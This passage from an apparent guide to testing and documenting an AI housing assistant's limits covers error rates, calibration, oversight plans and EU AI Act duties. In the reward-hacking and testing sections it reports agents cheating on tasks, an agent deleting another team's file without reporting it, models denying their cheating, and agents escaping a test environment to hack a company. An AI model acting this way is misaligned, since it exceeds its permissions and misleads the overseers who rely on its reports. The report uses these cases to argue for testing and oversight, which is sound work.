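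Poor inputs cause errors because they lack information the model needs. If a blurred photograph hides one digit of a date, the model may fill in a likely digit, and the answer will look just like one based on a clean scan.

In long material, a model has to pick out the sentence that matters from many similar ones. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models made less use of information in the middle of a long text than at either end. Newer models can handle far longer texts, so an office should test whether its own model has this weakness instead of assuming either way. Conflicting material is harder to fix with a better model, because two versions of a repair rule may not show which is current. The source can also be wrong. In the Washington Post test, chatbots often made errors because they cited inaccurate websites, which appeared to be partly AI-generated.

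Inconsistent answers arise because a model normally picks each word at random, weighted by probability. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it sometimes answered two and sometimes three. The wording of a question and what the system has stored about the user can also change the answer. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT and Google AI give incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, even as their accuracy improves. It is less clear how much the answer depends on who is asking. Researchers quoted in Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

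Agents go beyond their instructions for a different reason. Developers train agents partly by rewarding results, and an agent can learn shortcuts that earn the reward but defeat the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent's own account may not help either, which is another reason for testers to inspect the calendar itself. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

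### From suspicion to test

The office and the company can find and measure limits in four steps:

1. List candidate conditions. Good sources are the context document, complaints from clerks and tenants, past conversations, and the system card for the underlying model.
2. Build a test set for each condition, along with a comparison set that lacks the condition but is otherwise similar.
3. Run both sets on a fixed version of the whole system, through the channel that tenants use, and grade the results.
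4. Calculate the error rate and its interval, then write the entry.

The comparison set shows whether the condition is causing the errors. If 12 of 200 answers about recently changed rules are wrong but only 2 of 200 about older rules, the change is probably the cause. If both sets had 12 errors, an entry about recent changes would lead clerks to check the wrong conversations.

For the housing assistant, the test sets might be these:

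| Candidate condition | Test set | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | Questions on rule changes by quarter, with the rule store on and off | An old rule presented as current |
| Local or private knowledge | Questions about single blocks and crews' rotas | A specific answer that the office's records don't support |
| Weak language | The same questions in English, Spanish and Arabic | A wrong answer, or a refusal where the English question got an answer |
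| Poor input | Tenants' own photographs and telephone recordings | A wrong flat number, date or amount |
| Long or conflicting material | Late questions in long chats; two versions of one rule | A missed fact, or a silent choice between versions |
| Confident invention | Repair questions that no rule covers | A made-up rule |
| Inconsistency | 40 questions, each asked five times in different words | Answers that differ in substance |
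| Actions beyond instructions | Requests the assistant can meet only by exceeding its permissions | Any unauthorised change in the calendar |

Real questions from tenants, with the names removed, make better tests than invented ones, because staff tend to write questions in the office's own vocabulary. A clerk should write the correct answer before seeing the assistant's, since a fluent answer can easily persuade a grader. The office should also keep the questions from the company, which might otherwise adjust the assistant until it passes those 200 questions. The score would then be a poor guide to how well the assistant would answer the next 200. Gray Swan, a security start-up that publishes safety tests of AI models, keeps its benchmark questions private for a similar reason.

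Grading with another language model saves a lot of time, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that it can worsen the bias towards confident inventions. If the office uses a model this way, two clerks should regrade a sample of perhaps 50 answers and compare the grades.

Tests of the assistant's actions need a copy of the calendar that is disconnected from the real one. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A housing assistant is unlikely to do anything like that, but a test booking in the real calendar could still send a plumber to an empty flat.

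### How certain the error rate is

Suppose the testers ask 200 questions about tenancy rules on repairs that the city changed in the past 90 days, and 12 answers are wrong. The measured rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. Another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different figure, so the entry needs a range as well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for low error rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

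Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval is (0.0696 ± 0.0343) ÷ 1.0192, or about 3.5% to 10.2%. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For an office whose tenants ask 600 such questions a month, the best estimate is 36 wrong answers, but anything from 21 to 61 is plausible. One clerk might be able to handle 21 corrections a month but not 61. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many test questions.

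The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose the testers chose 20 changed rules and asked about each in ten different wordings, and all 12 errors concern the same two rules. The rule store probably has an old version of those two, and asking about them in more ways adds little. Reporting two faulty rules out of 20 would be more honest, and the interval for that is about 3% to 30%. To narrow it, the office would need to test more rules.

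A test with no failures needs a different calculation. Suppose testers try 300 times to make the assistant move an appointment for a caller who has not confirmed her identity, and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers cannot confidently rule out a 1% failure rate.

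If a test produces zero failures in n trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one failure in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure. This bound applies only to attempts like the testers' own. A former partner who finds wording that works will use it again, so his success rate could be far higher than 1%.

### Calibration and selective answering

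Accurate confidence scores for individual answers would help a clerk decide whether to trust a particular answer, which an average error rate doesn't do. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value of c.

To check this, testers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose the assistant reads 200 handwritten letters and misreads 20:

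| Letters in group | Average confidence | Read correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 97 (97%) | 2 points |
| 60 | 95% | 54 (90%) | 5 points |
| 40 | 90% | 29 (72.5%) | 17.5 points |

The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error. Here it is (100 × 2 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 17.5) ÷ 200, or 6 points. The assistant is overconfident in every group, and most overconfident on the hardest letters, so a clerk would be wrong to trust every score of 90% or more.

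Researchers disagree about how far to trust such scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Both can be true, but a tenant's rambling question about damp is very different from a multiple-choice item, so the office has to check the scores on its own tenants' questions.

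Selective answering puts the scores to use. The assistant answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and passes other questions to a clerk. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked

selective error = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

Raising the threshold usually lowers both. The office might see these results for 1,000 repair questions:

| Threshold | Answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective error | Passed to clerks |
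|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 850 | 85% | 34 | 4.0% | 150 |
| 90% | 600 | 60% | 9 | 1.5% | 400 |

The higher threshold prevents 71 of the 80 errors, but clerks would have to answer 400 questions, 329 of which the assistant would have got right. The lower threshold prevents only 46 errors but creates much less work for clerks. A supplier who quotes a 1.5% error rate without the coverage, meaning the share of questions the assistant answers, hasn't disclosed how many questions are left to clerks.

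A confidence threshold works only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this. An assistant that gave 92% confidence to every answer and was right 92% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The table of coverage and error shows whether the assistant's wrong answers do get lower scores.

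Kalai and colleagues suggest a scoring rule for choosing the threshold, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the system is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. If the office thinks a wrong answer about who pays for a boiler does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, then t/(1 − t) = 9 and the threshold is 90%. The threshold for questions about opening hours could be much lower.

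Some benchmarks of factual recall already count abstentions separately. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy alone. But it answered 99% of the questions (its coverage) and got 76% of those wrong (its selective error), compared with 48% and 54% for the newer model. Both models are now well behind the best, but a buyer comparing newer ones should ask for the same shares of correct, wrong and declined answers. AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, deducts a point for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50%.

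### Writing the entry

Many limitations documents contain a sentence like "The assistant may sometimes give inaccurate information". It is true of every system, so nobody can do anything with it. A useful entry starts from a condition that someone can recognise while there is still time to act:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Questions about repair rules that the city changed in the past 90 days |
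| How to recognise it | The answer cites a rule with a change date less than 90 days old in the rule store |
| Rate and interval | 12 of 200 answers wrong: 6% (95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%); 2 of 200 wrong for older rules |
| Consequence | A tenant may pay for a repair that the city owes her, or not report a fault |
| Required action | A clerk confirms the answer before the tenant relies on it |
| Test date and version | 16 November 2026; assistant 4.2, rule store of 13 November; chat in English and Spanish |

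The second field is the hardest to fill in. "The model is overconfident" describes a real problem, but a clerk can't see overconfidence in a transcript. The change date works because software can check it. For handwritten letters, the sign might be the handwriting or a confidence score below some tested value. If nobody can find a sign, the entry should include that fact, because the office will then have to check a sample of all conversations or accept the errors.

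The entry should state the consequence because an error rate doesn't show how much the errors matter. A 6% error rate on questions about opening hours would be a nuisance, but the same rate on gas leaks should stop the launch. The required action can be one line, since the office needs a separate, fuller plan for who does it and when. The entry should give the version of every component, as in the context document, and name the channel tested. The entry above doesn't apply to telephone calls because the testers didn't make any.

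### Using other people's measurements

Because testing costs money, an office may hope to use published results instead. Several groups tested chatbots' answers about voting before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Voting questions are fairly similar to a housing office's, since both involve local rules that change often. The reported error rates vary a great deal. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in May the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Gardner reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers to questions on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate.

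Much of this variation probably comes from what each group counted, since an incomplete answer isn't always wrong and a wrong answer isn't always harmful. Gardner also reports that only 5.9% of the October answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A housing office would also get different rates from the same transcripts depending on whether it counted every wrong detail or only those that could cost a tenant money. Testers should therefore write down what counts as a failure before they start.

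Error rates also varied widely between chatbots. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's, so the overall figure of 13.9% describes none of them well. It is unclear how much the access channel affected Claude's result. NPR reported in November that Anthropic had said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results through the web interface, which suggests the channel doesn't explain most of the errors.

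Anthropic's objection is still reasonable in principle. A group that tested five models with about 50 experts in January 2024 wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces "don't always provide the same answers as the chatbot web interfaces". A chat product may add instructions, a search tool or filters that a developer has to supply separately. The housing company should therefore test through the office's chat window and telephone line, even though sending questions straight to the model would be quicker.

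Scores on general benchmarks are even harder to carry over to real work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in October. It adds that benchmark scores can be misleading because benchmarks often measure progress over older models instead of comparing models with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them.

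The next round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), supports this. None of the six models evaluated met the staff standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer using the index to choose between them would not have expected this gap. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to have clerks check an AI grader. Epoch's tasks are those of a research group, so neither score predicts how well a model would explain a repair letter. But an office can copy the method by testing models on its own tasks against its own standard.

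For agents, the most relevant recent figures are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The share of runs with cheating ranged widely:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
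| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A difference of this size should influence which model the housing company builds on. But each figure is an average over scenarios, so the company can't simply copy it into the limitations document. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If that one scenario resembled moving appointments in a shared calendar, the relevant rate for the office would be 20%. The company should get the results for each scenario if it can, and then test the assistant with its own tools and permissions.

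### Limits nobody has found yet

People write tests for problems they suspect, so every test set will miss problems that nobody suspected. Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method that Kalai and colleagues also draw on, gives a rough estimate of how likely the next error is to be of a new kind. Suppose clerks read a random sample of conversations, find 60 wrong answers and sort them by cause. If nine of the causes appear only once, the chance that the next wrong answer will have a new cause is about 9 ÷ 60, or 15%. If every cause had appeared several times, the estimate would be close to zero. The method covers only errors that clerks can notice, and it assumes that tenants keep asking similar questions. A new telephone line or a cold winter would make the estimate out of date.

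Having people try to break the system without a script also helps, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the system is secure. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people tried to get past the safeguards of 26 models. Of their 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 participants had any success, so nearly three in four would have reported finding nothing. A housing office that hires one tester for a week could easily pick someone from that majority.

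The document should therefore make clear which conditions the testers never tried. "No known issues" is a bad entry because it could mean 3,000 clean trials or none. These wordings keep the cases apart:

- **Tested, no failures:** "The assistant refused all 300 requests to move an appointment without confirmed identity. A failure rate of up to about 1% remains possible."
- **Not tested:** "Calls in which a child interprets for a parent. The recordings include none. The repairs manager expects about 20 a month. Transfer these calls to a clerk until someone has tested them."
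- **Could not test:** "Whether tenants who received a wrong answer gave up on a repair. The office has no record of faults that nobody reported."

The "not tested" entry gives a reason, an expected number of cases and a temporary instruction, so an approver can decide whether 20 calls a month justify a new test or whether a clerk can take them. The list of untested cases can't be complete, and a very long one would make the important gaps hard to find. To keep it short, the writer can go through the fields of the context document and list each combination of user, language, channel and action that the office permits but nobody has tested. For the housing assistant, this would turn up Spanish telephone calls about recently changed rules, which the model entry above does not cover.

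## Turning each documented limit into an oversight measure

Each entry in the technical limitations document includes a required action, such as "A clerk confirms the answer before the tenant relies on it". Nobody can work from that line alone. It doesn't settle which clerk, how the conversation reaches her, what happens at two in the morning, or how many wrong answers the office will tolerate before it switches something off. The office and the company can settle these points in five steps:

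1. Ask whether the company can remove the limit. If two outdated rules in the rule store caused all 12 errors in a test, correcting them is cheaper than a year of checking.
2. If the limit remains, choose a measure: block the use, detect the condition, withhold the answer, pass the case to a person, sample afterwards, or accept the risk.
3. Name an owner, a trigger and a stopping rule.
4. Estimate how many errors the measure will leave and how many hours it will take. If either figure is too high, go back to step 2.
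5. Before launch, try the measure on the test conversations that exposed the limit.

### Choosing a measure

Blocking is the strongest measure. The company switches off a channel or removes a permission so that the condition cannot arise. For example, it can leave Arabic switched off on the telephone line. Once in place, a block takes no staff time and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But tenants lose a service, and some will need a staffed line instead.

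Sometimes software can detect the condition and deal with it immediately. If a photograph is blurred, the assistant can ask for another, and if a caller gives a flat number, it can read the number back. This works when the tenant can fix the problem. If the software only logs the condition, someone has to read the log for the detection to help.

The assistant can also withhold an answer, for instance when its search finds no rule that covers the question. It should then tell the tenant where to go next, because otherwise some tenants will give up, and an unreported leak may do more damage than a wrong answer.

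Passing the case to a person makes sense if the person can do better than the assistant. A clerk can look up a rule or read difficult handwriting, but she would also be guessing from a blurred photograph. A clerk also has to be available soon enough. The office's clerks are on duty for 50 of the week's 168 hours, so on a Friday evening "pass to a clerk" means waiting up to 62 hours. A tenant asking who pays for a boiler part can usually wait until Monday, but one with water coming through the ceiling needs help sooner.

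With sampling, clerks read a random selection of finished conversations. It comes too late to prevent an error, so it suits mistakes that are minor or easy to reverse. It is also the main option for conditions that have no recognisable sign.

The last option is to accept the risk, which should be a deliberate, recorded decision. In its Playbook, NIST recommends setting levels of risk tolerance, matching oversight resources to each level, and fixing a maximum risk above which an organisation won't deploy a system or will withdraw it early. NIST also wants go/no-go decisions to be independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests, so the company's product manager shouldn't accept a risk on the tenants' behalf. The head of the housing service also has a reputation to protect, which is a good reason to put every acceptance in writing with an end date.

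### Owner, trigger and stopping rule

The owner is one named person with the authority and time to carry out the measure. If the measure is assigned to "the clerks", each clerk can assume that the other is doing it. The trigger is an observable event that starts the measure. The stopping rule is the result at which the office suspends part of the service. The office should choose this rule before launch, because a manager who decides later will face pressure from a queue of tenants and a contract the city has already paid for.

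For the housing assistant, the plan might look like this:

| Limit | Measure | Trigger | Owner | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules changed in the past 90 days | Pass to a person, who confirms the answer | Recent change date in the rule store | Repairs manager | 15 wrong answers found in a week: assistant stops answering on changed rules |
| Handwritten letters | Pass to a person | Software recognises handwriting | Senior clerk | Backlog of two working days: assistant stops accepting them |
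| Blurred photographs | Detect, and ask for another | Sharpness below a tested value | Company's product manager | 3 misread dates in a monthly sample of 50: all photographs go to clerks |
| Questions that no rule covers | Withhold, and give the clerks' number | Search finds no rule | Company's product manager | Any invented rule about gas or electricity: assistant stops answering on that subject |
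| Arabic by telephone | Block | None; the option is off | Company's product manager | Stays off until someone has tested it |
| Callers without confirmed identity | Block changes in the calendar software | Identity check not passed | Repairs manager | One unauthorised change: all bookings stop |
| Calls in which a child interprets | Pass to a person | Caller says she is speaking for someone else | Senior clerk | Clerks cannot take the calls: office arranges an interpreter line |
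| Different answers about opening hours | Sample afterwards | 50 random conversations a month | Senior clerk | 4 wrong answers in a sample: assistant shows the web page instead |
| Stiff or repetitive wording | Accept until June 2027 | None | Head of the housing service | Complaints double: reopen the decision |

The trigger for calls in which a child is interpreting is the weakest in the table. The assistant would have to ask each caller whether they are speaking for someone else, and some who are will say no. The plan should record this weakness so that nobody assumes clerks are getting all 20 of these calls a month.

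Each stopping rule also needs a restart condition. If the office suspends bookings after one unauthorised change, the repairs manager might be allowed to resume them only after the company has found the cause and the assistant has passed the 300 identity tests again. Without such a condition, the person under most pressure from tenants will probably decide when to restart.

### How many errors remain, and what the checking costs

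The entry on recently changed rules shows how to do the fourth step. Testers found an error rate of 6%. If 800 of the month's 10,000 conversations meet the condition, rather than the 600 assumed earlier, the assistant would give about 48 wrong answers.

Software checks the change date of the rule behind each answer to see whether it is recent. If it finds 90% of the 800 conversations, it sends 720 to clerks, and those contain about 43 of the errors. If the clerks catch 80% of those errors, they miss 8.6. Another 4.8 are in the 80 conversations the software missed, so about 13 wrong answers remain.

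The software also raises false alarms, for example when an answer mentions a changed rule only in passing. If it flags 5% of the other 9,200 conversations, clerks have 460 more cases to review, for a total of 1,180. At three minutes each, the reviews take 59 hours a month.

The same calculation works for any measure that combines a detector with a reviewer:

errors left = N × e × (1 − d × r)

cases to review = N × d + (T − N) × f

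Here T is the total number of conversations, N is the number that meet the condition, and e is the error rate among those N. The detector finds a share d of those N conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. Reviewers catch a share r of the errors they see.

The 6% came from only 200 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 10.2%. The reviewers' 80% is an assumption, and in practice they may do much worse. The table shows how much the result depends on both:

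| Error rate | Wrong answers without checks | Left if reviewers catch 80% | Left if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 28 | 8 | 15 |
| 6% | 48 | 13 | 26 |
| 10.2% | 82 | 23 | 45 |

In the worst case, 45 wrong answers remain, almost as many as the 48 the office expected with no checks. The number of conversations the clerks read doesn't depend on the error rate or the reviewers' skill, so they spend 59 hours in every case, and a full rota doesn't show that the checks are working.

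The office can use those hours better by reducing false alarms. If the software flagged 1% of the other conversations instead of 5%, clerks would have 812 cases to review, which would take about 41 hours instead of 59. Or they could still spend 59 hours and give each case more than four minutes, which might help them catch more errors.

The first formula assumes that the software flags wrong answers as reliably as right ones, which may not be true here. If the rule store still holds an old version of a rule, that version has no recent change date, so the software fails to flag the conversations in which the assistant is wrong. If half of the 48 errors are in the 80 missed conversations, clerks would catch only 19, leaving 29. Testers can check for this by counting how many of the 12 wrong test answers the software flags, but 12 is a small sample, so the office should also compare the rule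 store with the city's list of changes every week.

Checking flagged conversations will also miss most errors of other kinds. In the comparison test, 2 of 200 answers about older rules were wrong. At that 1% rate, the other 9,200 conversations would contain 92 wrong answers, nearly twice as many as in the 800 risky ones. Reading all 9,200 would take 460 hours. A random sample of 300 would take 15 hours and turn up only about three errors, but the office would be able to see if the rate rose sharply.

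The office can also use these numbers to set a stopping rule. With a 6% error rate and clerks who catch 80% of errors, it should expect to find about 35 wrong answers on changed rules a month, or eight a week. By chance alone, the weekly count would reach 15 about once in 60 weeks. If the error rate doubled, the count would reach 15 in more than half of all weeks. A limit of 15 would therefore cause few needless shutdowns and still catch a serious decline fairly soon. But the count also falls when clerks stop looking carefully, so the repairs manager should treat any week in which clerks skipped more than a tenth of their cases as a failed check, whatever the count.

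Someone has to add up the hours before the plan is approved, because an approver who considers each entry separately could easily agree to all of them without noticing that the office doesn't have the staff. Handwritten letters take 20 hours a month. The 464 conversations that the sorting model sends to clerks as possible eviction cases take another 23, if three minutes is enough for each. With the changed rules and the random sample, the total is about 117 hours a month, or nearly three weeks of full-time work for one clerk.

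### Overseeing actions

A person has to approve actions that are hard to reverse before the assistant takes them.

Checking every action would waste most of the effort, because staff can restore most bookings until the crew sets out. Suppose the assistant moves 900 appointments a month and each approval takes three minutes. Approving them all would take 45 hours. If 60 of the moves affect same-day visits, when a crew may already be on the road, approving only those would take three hours.

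The approver should see the command the assistant is about to send, including the flat, the old time and the new time, because the assistant's summary could be wrong. If nobody responds within a set time, the command should lapse. For actions with serious consequences, AIUC also suggests dual control, in which two people must agree. That would be excessive for a $30 payment to a tenant but sensible for a change to the daily payment limit.

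Narrow permissions prevent a wrong action without anyone having to notice it. Recital 73 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. A calendar that rejects cancellations is one such constraint. Narrow permissions can also remove the need for approvals. If the assistant had no access to same-day visits, clerks would not have to approve moving them, but up to 60 tenants a month would have to contact the clerks instead.

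Staff also need a way to stop the assistant. Stopping it halfway through moving an appointment could leave a tenant without one, as a calendar failure could, so the stop control should complete or reverse any change in progress before it cuts off access. AIUC recommends testing whether intervention works. The housing office could do this on its copy of the calendar by stopping the assistant during 20 moves and counting the lost appointments.

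Organizations disagree about what the logs should contain. The Financial Stability Board's draft report on AI in finance includes logging a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. AIUC objected that this text may not reflect the steps the model actually took, so keeping it can give false assurance. It would rather log inputs and outputs, retrieved material, each command and its result, the permissions used, and any approvals or overrides. AIUC has a commercial interest in such records, but its argument is sound. The command the assistant sent to the calendar is more useful to an investigator than its explanation of why it moved an appointment.

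Overrides deserve their own regular review. DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse them, and to use patterns of disagreement in monitoring, training and updates. If clerks rejected 12 of the 60 same-day moves and 10 of those 12 concerned one building, the cause is probably in that building's data, and correcting the data would help more than asking the clerks to be more careful.

### Duties under the AI Act

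From December 2027, European Union law will require much of this for high-risk systems, such as a tool that assesses applications for social housing.

The European Commission's *Article 14* has the provider's side. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

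- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, are subject to a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under the law.

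The first item on the list depends on the limitations document, since overseers can't understand limits they haven't been told about. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to contain both the limitations and the oversight measures, but neither article explicitly requires the provider to match each limit to a measure. A provider could describe 20 limits and then offer the single measure "a trained person reviews the output". An authority might well find that this doesn't match the risks, but a deployer shouldn't wait for that and can ask for a table like the one above before it signs.

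The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who has the authority to override the tool but gets only 30 seconds per application arguably lacks the necessary support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

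Article 26 also requires the deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 sets no error rate for suspending use, so a city would still have to decide how many wrong assessments should lead its overseer to stop the tool.

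Official standards don't yet help with such numbers. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

#### Why a human reviewer does not change the risk class

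Under paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid these duties by having a person check every output, because human review doesn't change the system's intended purpose. The opposite reading would also be circular. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight took a system out of that class, any provider that complied with the article would no longer be subject to it.

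One of the Commission's examples is a system that flags applications for sickness benefits as possibly fraudulent. A human case handler assesses every flagged claim, but the system is still high-risk because the flag determines who faces extra scrutiny and delay. The housing office has a similar problem with detectors, since a reviewer sees only the cases the software sends her. She can clear an honest applicant the system flagged, but only after the applicant has waited.

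Human involvement can still support a claim to one of the Act's exemptions. The Commission gives two examples of chatbots for case handlers, and a person makes the final decision in both. The first chatbot answers legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits. It supplies part of the judgement, and it is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision. The second supplies facts such as the applicant's age, which the handler must review, and it qualifies for an exemption.

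The exemptions don't cover systems that profile people. Dividing a tool into parts doesn't make it exempt either, because the Commission would assess components that together influence a decision about someone as one system. It applies the same principle to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A city could therefore probably claim an exemption for software that summarises an interview while the clerk is present and able to check the summary, but it could not claim one once the summaries feed a ranking tool.

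### How banks handle a known weakness

Banks use statistical models to set prices and estimate losses, and they have long experience of managing models with known weaknesses. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong. It is no longer safe to assume that US banking rules require a compensating measure for a recorded weakness, though people often cite them as an example of such a requirement.

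On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

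Banks are still advised to match a model's weaknesses with oversight measures. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is finished, sound practice is to tell the people affected about its limitations and decide on controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank may need to rebuild it, adjust it or apply an overlay, a correction staff make to its output. For example, a bank whose model underestimates losses on loans to new businesses might add 10% to each estimate.

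Overlays work for numbers that are wrong in a consistent direction. The housing office could use one if the assistant's estimates of how long repairs take were always an hour short. An overlay can't correct most of the assistant's errors, such as a wrong statement about who pays for a boiler, so the office has to withhold those answers or have someone check them.

The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a problem, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. In the housing office, a clerk may have the expertise but not the standing, so the plan could let the senior clerk suspend answers about changed rules without asking anyone first.

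The revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not cover a bank's own version of the housing assistant. The agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls for these systems through its existing risk management. The OCC wrote in the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

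Examiners have since also received a framework from the OCC that includes risk tiers for agents and extensions to model risk management. It covers "human-in-the-loop" controls, where a person approves an action before it happens, and "human-on-the-loop" controls, where a person watches and can step in. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

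A housing office can use its own approval process to require a response to each known weakness, since it has no equivalent of a bank examiner to ask what it did. It can refuse to launch the assistant until every entry in the limitations document has either an oversight measure with an owner or a signed acceptance of the limitation with an end date.

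## Whether people act on documented limits: experiments and cases

The housing office's oversight plan depends on clerks noticing most of the wrong answers they review. Since at least 2019, researchers have tested whether people decide better when they know where an AI fails. After a warning, people often follow the AI less, but they usually become little or no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

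### Early experiments on knowing where an AI fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn an AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. They hired 25 online workers for each version of a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the worker could accept its verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. On average, accepting therefore paid more than pressing the button only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

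Nobody told the workers where Marvin failed, so they had to work it out from the result of each round. One worker had a Marvin that always misjudged small circles. She learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes before about round 45.

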